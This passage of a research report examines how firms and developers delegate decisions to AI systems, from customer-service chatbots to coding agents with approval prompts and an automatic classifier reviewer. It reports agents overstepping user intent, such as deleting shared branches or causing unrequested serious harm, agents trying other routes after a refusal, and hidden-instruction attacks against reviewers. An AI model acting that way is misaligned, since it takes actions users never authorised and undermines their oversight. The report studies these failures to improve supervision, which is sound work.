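This pattern could mean that real authority moved down to front-line staff. A new worker who cannot diagnose a payroll fault has to pass the case to her manager, even if her job description allows her to settle it. If the tool supplies the diagnosis, she can settle it herself without any change in her formal rights. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, the firm has moved knowledge to the person who already had the right to decide.

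Workers also seem to have retained some of the knowledge. When technical faults cut off the suggestions, those who had used the tool for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Workers who had followed suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement, but those who had mostly ignored them did not. Faults were rare, so this evidence is only suggestive.

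Requests for a manager may also have fallen because customers were calmer, even if workers were no better able to solve their problems. The developer had trained the tool to favour empathetic replies, and customers became noticeably more polite. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on actual escalations, so their count includes customers who asked for a manager but never reached one, and leaves out cases where the worker sought help herself.

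Even if more decisions stayed on the front line, workers did not necessarily make them. If a worker sends a suggested diagnosis she cannot judge, her manager has lost real authority over the case, but much of that authority has gone to the software. To find out how much, a firm would need to record who settled each case and check how often workers departed from suggestions in the kinds of cases they used to escalate.

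Knowing the solution also doesn't give staff permission to carry it out. At Alibaba, staff took about 36 seconds to identify the problem in chats that lasted nearly eight minutes on average. Ni and colleagues explain that chats can run much longer because staff have to get a seller or an internal system to approve the solution. The assistant could suggest speeding up an exchange, but neither it nor the worker could authorise one. About 38% of customers came back with the same problem within three days, and access to the assistant did not detectably change that share.

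### Klarna's claims and its return to human staff

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, let an assistant built on OpenAI's models answer customers directly. Klarna said in February 2024 (FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*) that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. The company also claimed that customer satisfaction matched that of human staff, repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11.

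These are all company claims, and they don't establish how many cases the software settled. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tested the assistant that year and found that it repeated the help pages accurately and soon passed him to a person. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) quotes him describing it "basically as a filter to get to customer support". This was one person's test, but if Klarna counted chats like his as the assistant's, then the assistant settled fewer than two-thirds of conversations.

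The time saving may partly reflect easier questions, as it may have for clinicians who used drafts. The fall in repeat enquiries is more informative, because a customer who gets a wrong answer often has to come back. But some customers give up instead, and a firm that counts only repeat enquiries will treat them as satisfied.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost, resulting in "lower quality". The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) reports that he was recruiting again so that customers could always speak to a person. The pilot for these hires had two workers at the time, and Klarna hoped such workers would eventually replace the few thousand support staff it employed through contractors.

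Headlines about Klarna's retreat from AI therefore overstated the change. A spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "very much still AI-first". That November, according to Customer Experience Dive, Siemiatkowski claimed that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million.

Promising customers access to a person still changes who decides. A customer who can always ask for a person can take her case away from the software, even when the software could continue, so the firm has less need to predict which cases will be too hard. This right does little for customers who cannot find out how to use it. Escalation rates are therefore harder to interpret once software answers first, because a low rate may mean that the software solved the problem or that customers could not reach a person.

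### What software may settle without an employee

A refund limit and a rule for handing cases over would show most directly what a firm has delegated, but Klarna's headline figures include neither. OpenAI describes the assistant as capable of "managing refunds and returns", which could mean explaining the policy, opening a request or paying the money. The assistant would be carrying out the refund, as well as replying to the customer, only if it paid the money.

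At Alibaba, customers first deal with a chatbot that looks up their orders and suggests solutions from a predefined set of actions. If that fails, the system can transfer them to a person in the same chat. Whoever writes the set of actions decides what the chatbot can offer, and support staff have no say in cases that end with the chatbot.

Alibaba's 21.5% usage rate therefore applies only to chats that the chatbot had failed to resolve. The firm can't treat it as the share of all cases that software could safely handle.

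A chatbot can answer many enquiries without making many important decisions. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* reports that a chatbot at Ingka, which runs most Ikea stores, can handle about 47% of customer enquiries. A question about opening hours and a disputed refund each count as one enquiry, but only the refund would cost the firm money.

The person who approves an action may be a customer rather than an employee. Klarna has announced a personal assistant for shoppers, separate from its support software. According to Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings*, the assistant makes bookings for customers and drafts emails for their approval. Klarna's staff have no part in approving the emails.

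### An airline answers for its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, ordered Air Canada to pay for a wrong statement its website chatbot had made about fares, although nobody at the airline had given the chatbot the right to change them.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. He booked flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within that time, but the airline refused because its policy ruled out applications after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page that explained this policy.

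Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Moffatt had claimed 880 Canadian dollars and received 650.88 in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

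The tribunal awarded Moffatt damages for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had carelessly given false information and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It did not find that the chatbot had changed the fare policy. The damages equalled the difference between the price paid and the bereavement fare, so Moffatt received roughly the discount the chatbot had described. The chatbot therefore had considerable real authority over what the airline paid, even though it lacked formal authority.

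Air Canada's staff had the right to correct the chatbot, and one of them admitted in February 2023, after Moffatt had flown, that it had used "misleading words". Moffatt had phoned the airline on the day of the first booking, and a representative gave an estimate of the reduced fare. There was no evidence that they discussed applying for it after travel. An employee therefore spoke to Moffatt in time to correct the chatbot, but apparently didn't know what it had written.

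The case does not require firms to honour every mistake. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it failed to produce, and another company might show that it had tested its system carefully. Barry Sookman's legal commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the decision an "incremental development" of the law on automated tools. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the decision leaves the chatbot's technology unclear, so the case may not have involved generative AI. This matters little for responsibility, because the tribunal's reasoning would have been the same for an ordinary web page.

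### What override studies could have predicted

Support staff left most suggestions unused, as Boston's inspectors and most clinicians had done, so the earlier studies were a fair guide to how staff would treat suggestions. The studies were less useful for predicting how this would change, because Boston's pilot was over in two months, while the support workers who had followed the fewest suggestions at first were still following more of them after five months.

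When software replies without an employee seeing the case first, there is no override rate to predict. Past overrides can still help a firm estimate what will happen to quality if it knows which replies were wrong. Suppose software suggests 1,000 replies, of which 70 are wrong. Staff send 400 of the suggestions, including 10 wrong ones, and write the other 600 replies themselves. With this 60% override rate, automation could increase or reduce errors, depending on how many of the staff's own replies are wrong. If 30 are wrong, customers receive 40 wrong replies in total, and letting the software answer alone would raise this to 70. If 90 are wrong, customers receive 100 wrong replies, and automation would reduce this to 70.

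This estimate works only for cases in which the software made a suggestion. At the software company, the tool normally gave none in 30% to 40% of chats, partly because it lacked training data on some topics. An agent working alone would have to answer these customers or hand them over, and the records of followed and ignored suggestions can't show how well it would answer. Zivich and colleagues faced the same gap when they had data only on men. A firm could narrow the gap by having the software draft replies in these cases and having experienced staff grade them before any customer sees them.

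Override studies also could not have shown who would find the mistakes afterwards. In Boston and Allegheny County, the person who might disagree with the software was an employee with access to other information. Air Canada's error came to light because a customer kept a screenshot and pursued a refund for months. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that no refund is available, the customer may believe it and never complain. Firms that rely on complaints to find errors will therefore probably hear more about false promises than about false refusals.

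Reading every reply before it is sent would catch some of both, but it is expensive. At Klarna's claimed volume of 2.3 million conversations a month, reviewing each for one minute would take about 38,000 hours, or roughly 240 full-time workers. That is about a third of the 700 workers whose work the assistant was supposedly doing. A firm could instead require approval only for individual actions such as payments, as developers often do with coding agents. But a false refusal involves no payment, so it would never trigger a request for approval. To find false refusals, someone has to read a random sample of the cases the software closed.

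## Developers who approve the actions of coding agents

A coding agent edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In its most cautious setting, it asks for approval before each step, so a developer may answer dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Most figures on how people answer come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. University researchers have added surveys and a long study of one firm.

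### From a request to finished code

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug that puts the wrong date on invoices. The agent reads the relevant files and may propose a plan, such as correcting the date function and adding a test. If she accepts, it edits the files and runs the test. Before it installs a package or deletes an old file, it may show her an approval prompt. At the end she sees a diff, which lists the lines the agent added and removed. She then opens a pull request (a proposal to merge the change into the company's shared code), and a colleague reviews it.

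She and her colleague exercise three different decision rights along the way:

| Decision | What the person sees | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | The goal and the approach, in ordinary language | Sends the agent back before it has changed anything |
| Approving an action | Usually a single command | Blocks that command, though the agent may try another route |
| Accepting the code | The diff | Keeps the change out of the shared code, but does not undo what the agent did on the way |

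A developer can read the code carefully and still miss what the agent did. For example, the diff would look the same whether or not the agent read a file of passwords while fixing the date.

Approval prompts are also hard to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, plans and diffs give people the most information, but most prompts in commercial products show a single raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The request looks routine, but the script could contain anything, and approving the command allows all of it to run.

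Developers are asked to approve only the actions that the agent's settings have not already allowed or blocked. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software first checks for rules that forbid the action, then applies the current permission mode, then looks for rules that allow the action. The modes range from manual approval, through automatic approval of file edits, to bypassing the prompts altogether.

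Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user gave about four instructions, and each led to about ten actions. A language model identified the meaningful decisions in the transcripts and classified each by who had made it. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

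That split describes who made the choices, but not who could have stopped them. A user who read and approved every command would still count as leaving the "how" to the agent. To find out who could have stopped a choice, we need to know what people refuse.

### Rejected plans and approved actions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93% for prompt approvals.

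Anthropic, the vendor, published these figures from its own data to explain why it was making an automatic reviewer the default, so it had a reason to stress how little attention people pay to prompts. It gave no sample size or period for the two figures and did not define "reject". If replying "fine, but keep the old function name" counts as rejecting the plan, the 39% includes many small corrections.

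Developers may refuse only 3% of actions because they approve without looking or because few actions need refusing, and the same ambiguity applies to any low override rate. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so a developer could read every one and still refuse very few. But most of the 1,053 paid testers in an Anthropic experiment approved a dangerous command, which suggests that many people do not look closely.

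The gap between plans and actions also looks smaller when counted per task. A developer who has an independent 3% chance of refusing each prompt has about a 39% chance of refusing at least one of 16 (1 − 0.97¹⁶), the same as the chance of rejecting one plan. Refusals probably cluster in a few sessions, which would lower the chance, but developers who see many prompts may still stop something fairly often. The low refusal rate matters because they are unlikely to stop any particular harmful command.

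Developers have good reasons to challenge plans more than individual commands. A developer knows what she wants the software to do, so she has the knowledge to judge the goal and approach an agent proposes. She may know much less about the effects of a long command. She also sees only one plan where she might see thirty approval prompts, and changing the plan alters everything that follows.

Refusing a command may change little about what a coding agent does. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests while debugging. The agent stopped asking and tried another approach, but the developer could not tell whether it respected the limits. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let developers distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. At present, a developer who refuses to let an agent open a password file may not have told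 it to avoid solutions that need the password.

### Permissions that outlast the session

Many developers no longer approve each action individually. As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without a prompt. Anthropic says 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost any code and so have much the same effect. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

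Some people skip the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at least once bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 25% figure is a better guide to everyday use because the 62% includes people who did this only once.

The 97% approval rate excludes every action these settings allow. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions. If standing permissions let 70 through and the developer refuses 3% of the other 30, she refuses about one action in 100. She keeps formal authority because she can still delete her rules, but the agent has real authority over most of what it does. A team leader who waives approval for refunds under 100 dollars is in the same position, except that her rule limits the amount, while a rule that allows Python sets no comparable limit.

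Salerno and colleagues warn against treating a standing permission as a considered choice to delegate, since repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline. One of their interviewees complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. A tool that adapted to such a person's approvals would record the habit as a preference.

Writing the rules more carefully may not solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than asking them about each action or having a model review it. When participants could set standing rules, they mostly chose "ask", which left the decisions until they had the least time to make them. Yet participants had explicitly approved most of the overreach that occurred.

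### Why automatic approval and interruptions can both rise

A developer can supervise an agent by approving each action, or by letting it run and stepping in when it goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows that as people gain experience, they let agents run more often and also step in more often.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Meanwhile, interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

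The two trends are compatible because a person who approves every action can correct the agent at the next prompt and rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who has switched off the prompts has to interrupt to correct it. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent and have not necessarily stopped supervising it.

Could the switch to automatic approval account for the whole rise? Suppose people interrupt a fixed share *m* of turns in manual sessions and a fixed share *a* in automatic ones, and both kinds of session have the same number of turns. Then:

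$$0.8m + 0.2a = 5\% \qquad\qquad 0.6m + 0.4a = 9\%$$

The solution is *m* = 1% and *a* = 21%. People would have to interrupt 21 times as often in automatic sessions as in manual ones, which seems extreme. Experienced users therefore probably interrupt more for other reasons as well. Anthropic suggests that they may attempt harder tasks and may have a better sense of when the agent needs help.

The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users might have favoured automatic approval even in their first week. Manual approval was also the default, so part of the early trend may just reflect people learning how to change the setting.

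Only some interruptions are overrides. Anthropic used its own model to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had received enough help. Experienced users interrupt 9% of turns. If their reasons follow the same distribution, they supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns (32% of 9%).

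The agent also decides when to consult the user. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. This gives the user a real say over the plan, but only among options the agent has selected. Recruiters who received the AI interviewer's recordings were in a similar position, since they based their decisions on evidence that software had gathered.

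It is hard to tell how closely people watch the rest of the time. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which a person could easily follow. By early January, the longest one in a thousand turns ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people would watch all of that.

Researchers outside Anthropic can now examine some of this behaviour in *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real coding sessions that covered 707 code repositories by September. It counts three kinds of pushback: corrections, rejections and reports that the result is broken. In one session, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting even after the user corrected it. She would look firmly in control if judged by the number of her interventions, but her corrections had no effect.

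### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Usage logs record what people clicked but not how closely they looked. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how they review an agent's code and approve its actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Careful code review is therefore a poor guide to how a developer handles approval prompts.

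The 61% sounds worse than it is, because it includes anyone who often approved even one of the survey's seven kinds of action without close review. For any single kind, the share of all respondents who did so ranged from 21% (reading passwords and other sensitive files) to 36% (using the internet or connected tools).

These figures also suggest that the habit is concentrated in certain people. If each of the seven kinds of action had the lowest rate, 21%, and developers' answers about them were independent, then 81% of developers would have named at least one kind (1 − 0.79⁷). Only 64% did, which means many developers must have been approving several kinds.

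Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked how much autonomy developers gave their agents for 11 activities, such as testing, planning, documentation and security work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, far more than the 2.1% explained by differences between activities. Neither explained the remaining 70% or so, which may include developers treating particular activities in their own way.

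Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Some of these developers may be watching the agent's work instead of its requests for approval, but the survey cannot establish that.

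Salerno and colleagues found that developers were somewhat more careful. They interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% paid more attention to requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 63.6% paid more attention to unexpected requests.

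A developer could therefore approve 97% of prompts and still check the few that matter, but she may not be able to pick these out at a glance. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, yet a fifth of Wu and colleagues' respondents often let agents read sensitive files without looking closely at the request. The surveys reached different people, so these results don't directly contradict each other. But a developer who only skims requests can't reliably enforce an absolute limit on what agents access.

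Both surveys relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, and people may remember being more careful than they were. Wu and colleagues also discarded about two-thirds of their submissions as incomplete, careless, duplicated or otherwise suspect. They did not ask whether respondents had standing rules that suppress prompts. They also point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable.

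### Accepting code when reviewers run out of time

If developers let most actions through, a company depends more on the people who accept the finished code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged.

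By April 2026, developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests each as in early 2025. He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase, of about 1.46 times, to developers adopting and using AI, but the tools were not randomly assigned, and both figures measure only output.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, because it also had more developers, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to deal with. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of where the extra work went:

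| Type of human review | For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | For the 310 that replaced them by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | About 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | About 150 |
| No human review | 11 | About 100 |

Reviewers were commenting on more pull requests than before, but most of the increase was in pull requests approved without comment and code that no colleague had reviewed. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Aghion and Tirole's account predicts this pattern for an overloaded superior.

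Reviewers seem more likely to have approved code with little scrutiny because they lacked time than because they trusted the AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review after the June announcement. They also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. The share of pull requests written by AI, about 90% by the end, also points to lack of time.

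Automated review filled much of the gap, rising from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. Because 68% had a human review, at least 52% must have had both kinds (84% + 68% − 100%), so the 84% figure does not show that software had taken over the decision in that many cases. Late in the period, the company also began approving some pull requests automatically. For those, the right to accept the code had passed from individual reviewers to whoever set the approval rule.

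The company saw no obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers' follow-up bug fixes did not point to a problem with AI-written code. He and colleagues treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. These counts include only faults that someone has found, and fewer people were now reading the code.

Reviewers who do read the code may not understand all of it. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that, with three hours to deliver something, they read none of the code and shipped it once it passed a test. A test gives some protection, but only against the faults it checks for.

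He and colleagues studied one firm that was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools. Firms with less new code to review may have kept up better.

### What inspectors and clinicians would have predicted

The earlier cases were a reasonable guide to how developers treat agents' plans. Boston's inspectors skipped most of the restaurants that only an algorithm had picked, and clinicians didn't use most drafts. Developers reject 39% of plans, and they too are overriding proposals about a goal they already have in mind. The exact rates are not comparable, because the inspectors couldn't have visited every restaurant and a rejected plan may come back with one line changed.

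Those override rates would have very poorly predicted how developers treat single actions, partly because far fewer commands than drafts deserve to be refused. A clinician may discard a harmless draft because she would rather say something else, but a developer seldom cares which harmless command the agent uses to list some files. Refusing a command also stalls the developer's task, whereas the inspectors could ignore a ranking without creating extra work for themselves.

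The simulation in which physicians missed most of the serious errors in AI drafts was a better warning, especially since harmful commands are probably rarer than faulty drafts. Salerno and colleagues also cite older research on browser and phone warnings, which found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. That research involved no predictions or rankings, but it came closer to predicting the 97% than any study of risk scores.

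The behavior of hotline workers in Allegheny County helps explain both results. They resisted wrong scores when they knew something about the family that the tool had missed. Developers have this kind of outside knowledge about their own intentions, but often not about what a command will do. The reasons Wu and colleagues' respondents gave for intervening fit this pattern, with 65% saying the agent had misunderstood the task and only 34% mentioning a risky or destructive command.

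If knowledge makes the difference, a better approval request should change the result. Wu and colleagues propose testing whether people decide better when a request previews its effects, such as which files a command would delete. In their survey, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands or the reading of sensitive files without close review. This hints that previews might help, but these developers may simply be more careful. A test would show that previews improve decisions if developers who saw them refused more of the harmful commands without also refusing more of the harmless ones.

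## Automatic reviewers that approve actions in place of people

Anthropic's Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a second model approves or blocks actions on the developer's behalf, whereas a clearer approval prompt would still leave the developer to approve each action. Auto mode became the default on several plans on 14 August 2026.

### How auto mode settles a request

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the software runs file reads and searches immediately because they can't change anything. It also immediately runs edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse later. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, first go to the second model, called a classifier. Narrow standing permissions still apply, but the software suspends any that are broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as a rule allowing every Python command.

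The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that favours blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it makes a final decision. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the file and web page contents because they might include hostile instructions.

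The classifier's decision depends largely on what the user asked for. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete branches (separate lines of work) from the shared server. The classifier should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer. The agent then looks for a safer way to do the job or asks her. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

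The second look makes the classifier block fewer harmless actions but miss more harmful ones. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, the share that got through rose from 6.6% with the quick check to 17% with the full process. With so few cases, the true figure for the full process could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In auto mode, Anthropic has made most of this trade between interruptions and risk, which developers make for themselves when they are prompted to approve actions.

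In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who had asked the agent to tidy up a pull request had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

### From an option to the default

Anthropic launched auto mode for its Team plans in March 2026, and an administrator had to approve it first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that auto mode became the default on 14 August for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had already chosen another default kept it.

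On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its Claude apps on the same plans. Many users of those apps do not write software, but the safety data Anthropic published with the announcement cover only Claude Code.

Auto mode became the default for large organisations a little later. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* shows that in late September, Claude Code sessions on Enterprise plans and most cloud platforms still started with manual approval. By late November, Anthropic's *permission modes* listed auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan and provider. The exceptions include scripted runs with nobody present to answer a prompt, and organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law.

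OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a mode called Auto-review that is comparable to Anthropic's. According to Salerno and colleagues, Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approval and decisions by a model.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products by hiding malicious instructions in material that the agents would read. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. These results are weak evidence of which reviewer is better, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models with no reviewer, so auto mode had almost none to stop. Without a reviewer, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that Auto-review prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise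 have worked. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test.

### Paid testers against the classifier

Anthropic's main evidence for the change is an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on code in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if a tester approved it. Anthropic then checked whether the classifier would have blocked the same commands.

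Testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The published overlap is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both the classifier and the testers, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding the testers to the classifier raises the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points but requires a person to answer every prompt.

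The testers also stopped only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed (six of 116), compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. The commands that the classifier missed probably looked more innocent to people too.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the difference, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start.

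Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in the experiment, and a reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from staff use suggests that the classifier does not refuse everything, though that figure came from an earlier test.

### Would developers be more careful with their own systems?

The testers were probably less careful than developers would be at work. They had no code or data of their own to lose, were paid to get through a session, and lacked the knowledge that makes some commands alarming. A developer who sees a command to empty a database called "orders" knows whether it holds last year's test data or this morning's sales. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% of practitioners said they were more careful with permission requests at work than on personal projects, and 82.2% were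 more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, like the one the testers used.

However, the experiment may overstate how well people catch bad commands. People tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and the swapped commands were blatant, whereas bad commands in real work may be harder to spot.

So the 13.6% is an unreliable estimate of how developers behave on their own machines. The finding that adding a person to the classifier helps only a little is more reliable. If developers at work caught three times as many of the classifier's misses as the testers did, they would stop 18 instead of six, and the gain would rise from 0.6 to 1.7 points. Even a person who never missed anything could add only 11 points, because the classifier had already blocked the rest.

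A developer who does read every command may be worse off handing that job to an automatic reviewer. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for her, and advises against using it in place of careful review on high-stakes systems. Some of the 52 real cases in Anthropic's test set came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so people do sometimes stop actions that matter.

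### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

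These are shares of flagged sessions, which makes them hard to interpret. They could differ even if the two modes were equally dangerous. For example, if each mode had 10,000 sessions, with serious harm in ten, and the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 automatic ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions flagged or the total in each mode, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

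The users also differed, because auto mode was still optional and people had chosen it, perhaps for safer tasks. It worked only with Anthropic's newer models, while some manual sessions may have used older ones that made more mistakes.

Many users in manual mode have standing permissions, so some of the harm in "manually approved" sessions may have come from commands that no person saw. The result would still count in favour of auto mode over manual mode as people use it, but it would not show how well people judge a prompt in front of them.

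The grading adds uncertainty because a model judged both how bad the harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Anthropic was also deciding whether to make its own product the default. The result could still be right, and it agrees with the experiment. But the experiment deserves much more weight because it tested people and the classifier on the same commands.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on business plans produce about 25% more pull requests. Those users chose the mode themselves, and the figure measures only output.

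### An independent study of everyday tasks

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a simulated-day experiment with 113 participants who lived in the United States and did not work in software. They resemble the people who will encounter automatic review in ordinary apps. Each participant supervised an assistant through the same 18 actions, from sorting the inbox to booking a ride to the airport. The user's instructions required 11 of these actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a 25-dollar lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

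Participants in one group approved or refused each action themselves. For the second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Who settled permissions | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
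|---|---|---|---|
| Participant, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model, referring some actions to the participant | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Participant's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach actions they were prompted about. Those approvals account for 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. Some people reversed themselves within minutes. Participants were prompted 56 times about an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved it 24 times.

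Yan could not establish why this group approved more at the prompt than the others, who saw all seven overreach actions. Assignment was not fully random, because all late recruits went into the rules group, but the result was similar without them. The gap between the rules and the model's review was less certain than the gap between the rules and approving everything.

In the middle row, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participant, so a person made the final decision on each, and participants approved 46% of them. The model also referred three of the 11 required actions, which the user wanted done. If its referrals had been refusals, it would have blocked all of the overreach and those three required actions. This is only an illustration, because it rests on one fixed verdict for each of 18 actions.

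Approving overreach isn't always a mistake, because users are entitled to want more than they asked for. Of the 34 people who approved every action themselves, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which is hard to see as a failure of oversight. If that phone call is excluded, this group blocked 68% of the overreach.

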